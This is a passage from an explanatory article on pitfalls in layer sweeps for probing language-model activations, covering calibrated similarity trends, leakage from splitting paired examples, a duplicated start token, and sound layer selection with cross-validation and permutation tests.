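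In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. That family has only four sizes, so the exact values mean little. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. However, their explanation doesn't easily account for the result with unbiased CKA, because that measure's average chance score is zero at every layer.

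This objection is about the size of the calibrated score. The p-value still validly tests whether two models are more similar than chance, as long as the items are interchangeable under the shuffle.

The overlap in neighbours remained after calibration, but it may reflect only broad categories. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement for one language model and one vision model with a much larger collection of items. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may both list one car as a neighbour of another because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, and the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours at 1% of the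 items, the overlap was stable as the collection grew.

Newer language models that score higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks than those in the original study did not continue its upward trend in similarity. These checks leave good evidence that language and vision models group the world into similar broad categories, but not that they are approaching one detailed representation.

### When two versions of one example are split

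A held-out score can also mislead if the test data contain near-copies of the training data. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) describes a case from a study of texts that contradict what a model learned in training. Yen trained a probe on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish examples with such a conflict from those without. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs questions with passages. Each example has two versions, one whose passage gives the correct answer and one where a wrong answer replaces it.

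Each example has two versions that are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If a researcher splits the activations at random, one version often lands in the training data and the other in the test data. A linear probe on activations with thousands of values can easily fit 852 training labels by memorising individual examples. It then gives the test version the label of the matching training version, which is wrong. At layer 8, accuracy was 0.244 with this split, far below chance, and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept together in either the training or the test data.

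A simple model gives an estimate of how strong the leak was. If the probe copies the twin's label on a share c of the test items and is right on 56% of the rest, its accuracy is 0.56 × (1 − c). An accuracy of 0.244 then implies that c is about 0.56, so the probe would have copied the label on more than half of the test items.

A leak can also change which layer looks best, because individual examples are easier to recognise at some layers than at others. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.80 at layer 6 and 0.75 at layer 20 when each pair stays on one side of the split. With a leaky split and twins that have opposite labels, the probe wrongly copies the twin's label on 40% of items at layer 6 and 8% at layer 20. Measured accuracy is then 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 at layer 6 and 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69 at layer 20, so the researcher would choose layer 20 even though layer 6 is better. If the twins had the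 same label, as two paraphrases of one true statement do, copying would raise the score, most of all at layers where examples are easy to recognise.

The layer-0 baseline is especially vulnerable when the researcher averages token vectors, because the twins share most of their words. If twins have opposite labels, the baseline's accuracy could fall below chance, making the later layers seem to contribute more than they do. If they have the same label, a probe that has only memorised examples could be mistaken for evidence of a lexical shortcut.

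In Yen's study, choosing the layer by held-out accuracy on the leaky split gave layer 20. Yen then tested the probe on a different task, in which the model split biographies into separate claims. Each biography contained an altered year, which the model sometimes changed back to the true one. The probe had to separate 108 claims with the true year from 62 with the altered one. Its AUC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

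However, the leak can't be the only reason for this poor choice. When Yen kept the pairs together, average accuracy was still higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). The training task and the new task had different best layers, and no way of splitting the training data would have shown this.

### One start token too many

Errors in preparing the text can also change which layer is selected. Inputs to many models should begin with a special start token. The template that formats a chat often inserts this token already, and if the tokenizer adds its own, the model receives two. Yen found this mistake in the same project's experiments with Mistral-7B. With the duplicate token, the probe performed at chance at layer 18 (AUC 0.534). After Yen corrected the mistake, both the selected layer and the AUC changed.

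The number of claims in which the model contradicted its source also rose from 76 to 82, so the correction changed the test set along with the activations. Yen doesn't interpret the new AUC, because this model had no random directions for comparison. The case therefore shows only that the original chance-level result was unreliable.

A duplicated start token also directly affects layer 0 when researchers average the token vectors. Suppose two texts each contain ten different tokens besides the start token, with none of the ten in common, and all different tokens have embeddings of equal length at right angles. The cosine between the averaged vectors is 1/11, or 0.09, with one start token per text, and 4/14, or 0.29, with two. Printing the token IDs of a few inputs before running the sweep is enough to catch the mistake.

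### A sound way to choose

To prevent leaks, a researcher should split the data before training any probe and keep all versions of an example in the same split. If the claim is meant to hold for new topics, each topic should also stay within one split. The researcher can then choose the layer on the validation data and test it once on the test data. In the 33-layer example, the researcher might choose layer 12 because it scored 0.60 on the validation data by chance, but its accuracy on new test items would average 0.50.

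Cross-validation makes this possible with less data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the training data into five parts, keeping each pair together, and scored each part with probes trained on the other four. Of the 32 layers, it chose the one with the highest AUROC, or the earliest if several tied. It didn't use the evaluation sets to choose the layer, so the choice couldn't bias the results on those sets in that layer's favour.

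A single score at a layer chosen on validation data needs no correction for the number of layers. If the claim is about the best layer in the sweep, or there is too little data for a separate test set, the researcher needs the permutation test that finds the maximum again in every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues point out that the shuffles also have to preserve any groups in the data. For pairs with one positive and one negative version, the researcher can swap each pair's labels with probability one half, using the same swaps at every layer.

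To show where a property first becomes readable, *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) reports an onset rather than a maximum, which is the wrong summary for that question. The onset is the point where the score passes a threshold and stays above it over consecutive layers. If the score only had to pass the threshold, a single score that was high by chance in an early layer could be mistaken for the onset.

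### Errors that remain after a sound choice

A layer chosen using validation data can fail under other conditions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, the researchers' standard validation procedure led to layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes. Both probes were weak or near chance in most evaluations. The researchers reported these results as controls and used role-play examples to choose later layers for the two probes, but the later layers weren't reliably better. One probe's scores ranged from 0.170 to 0.862 at layer 22, compared with 0.472 to 0.645 at layer 4.

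A permutation test can also show that the labels are related to the activations without showing that the probe found the intended property. In Yen's test on biographies, the highest AUC over 21 layers had a p-value of 0.0005. But when Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions at layer 28, 95% of the AUCs fell between 0.09 and 0.91, so the two groups of claims evidently differed along many directions. After correction for the number of layers, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only for two of the three methods Yen used to draw them.

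The most important source of error in layer sweeps is a real signal that comes from the words alone. Leung's sentiment probe would pass every step above, just as easily at layer 0 as at any later layer.

Robbani's results contain a less extreme case. The prompts named each group with words such as "Democrat" and "Hindu", and a small text-embedding model given only these descriptions produced correlations of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey answers. Robbani therefore subtracted what the wording could explain from the correlation at one attention head. In five of the six kinds of group, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.59 remained. In the sixth, race and religion, the remaining correlation was 0.23 (p = 0.056), although the search over all locations had passed the maximum-based test (p = 0.016).

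To test whether the chosen layer improves on the words alone, the researcher can compare its probe with an input-mean probe on the same test items. Suppose that on 100 independent items, the chosen layer's probe alone is right on 15 and the input-mean probe alone is right on 5. The chosen layer's probe is then more accurate by 10 percentage points. If the two probes were equally good, a split of those 20 items at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.
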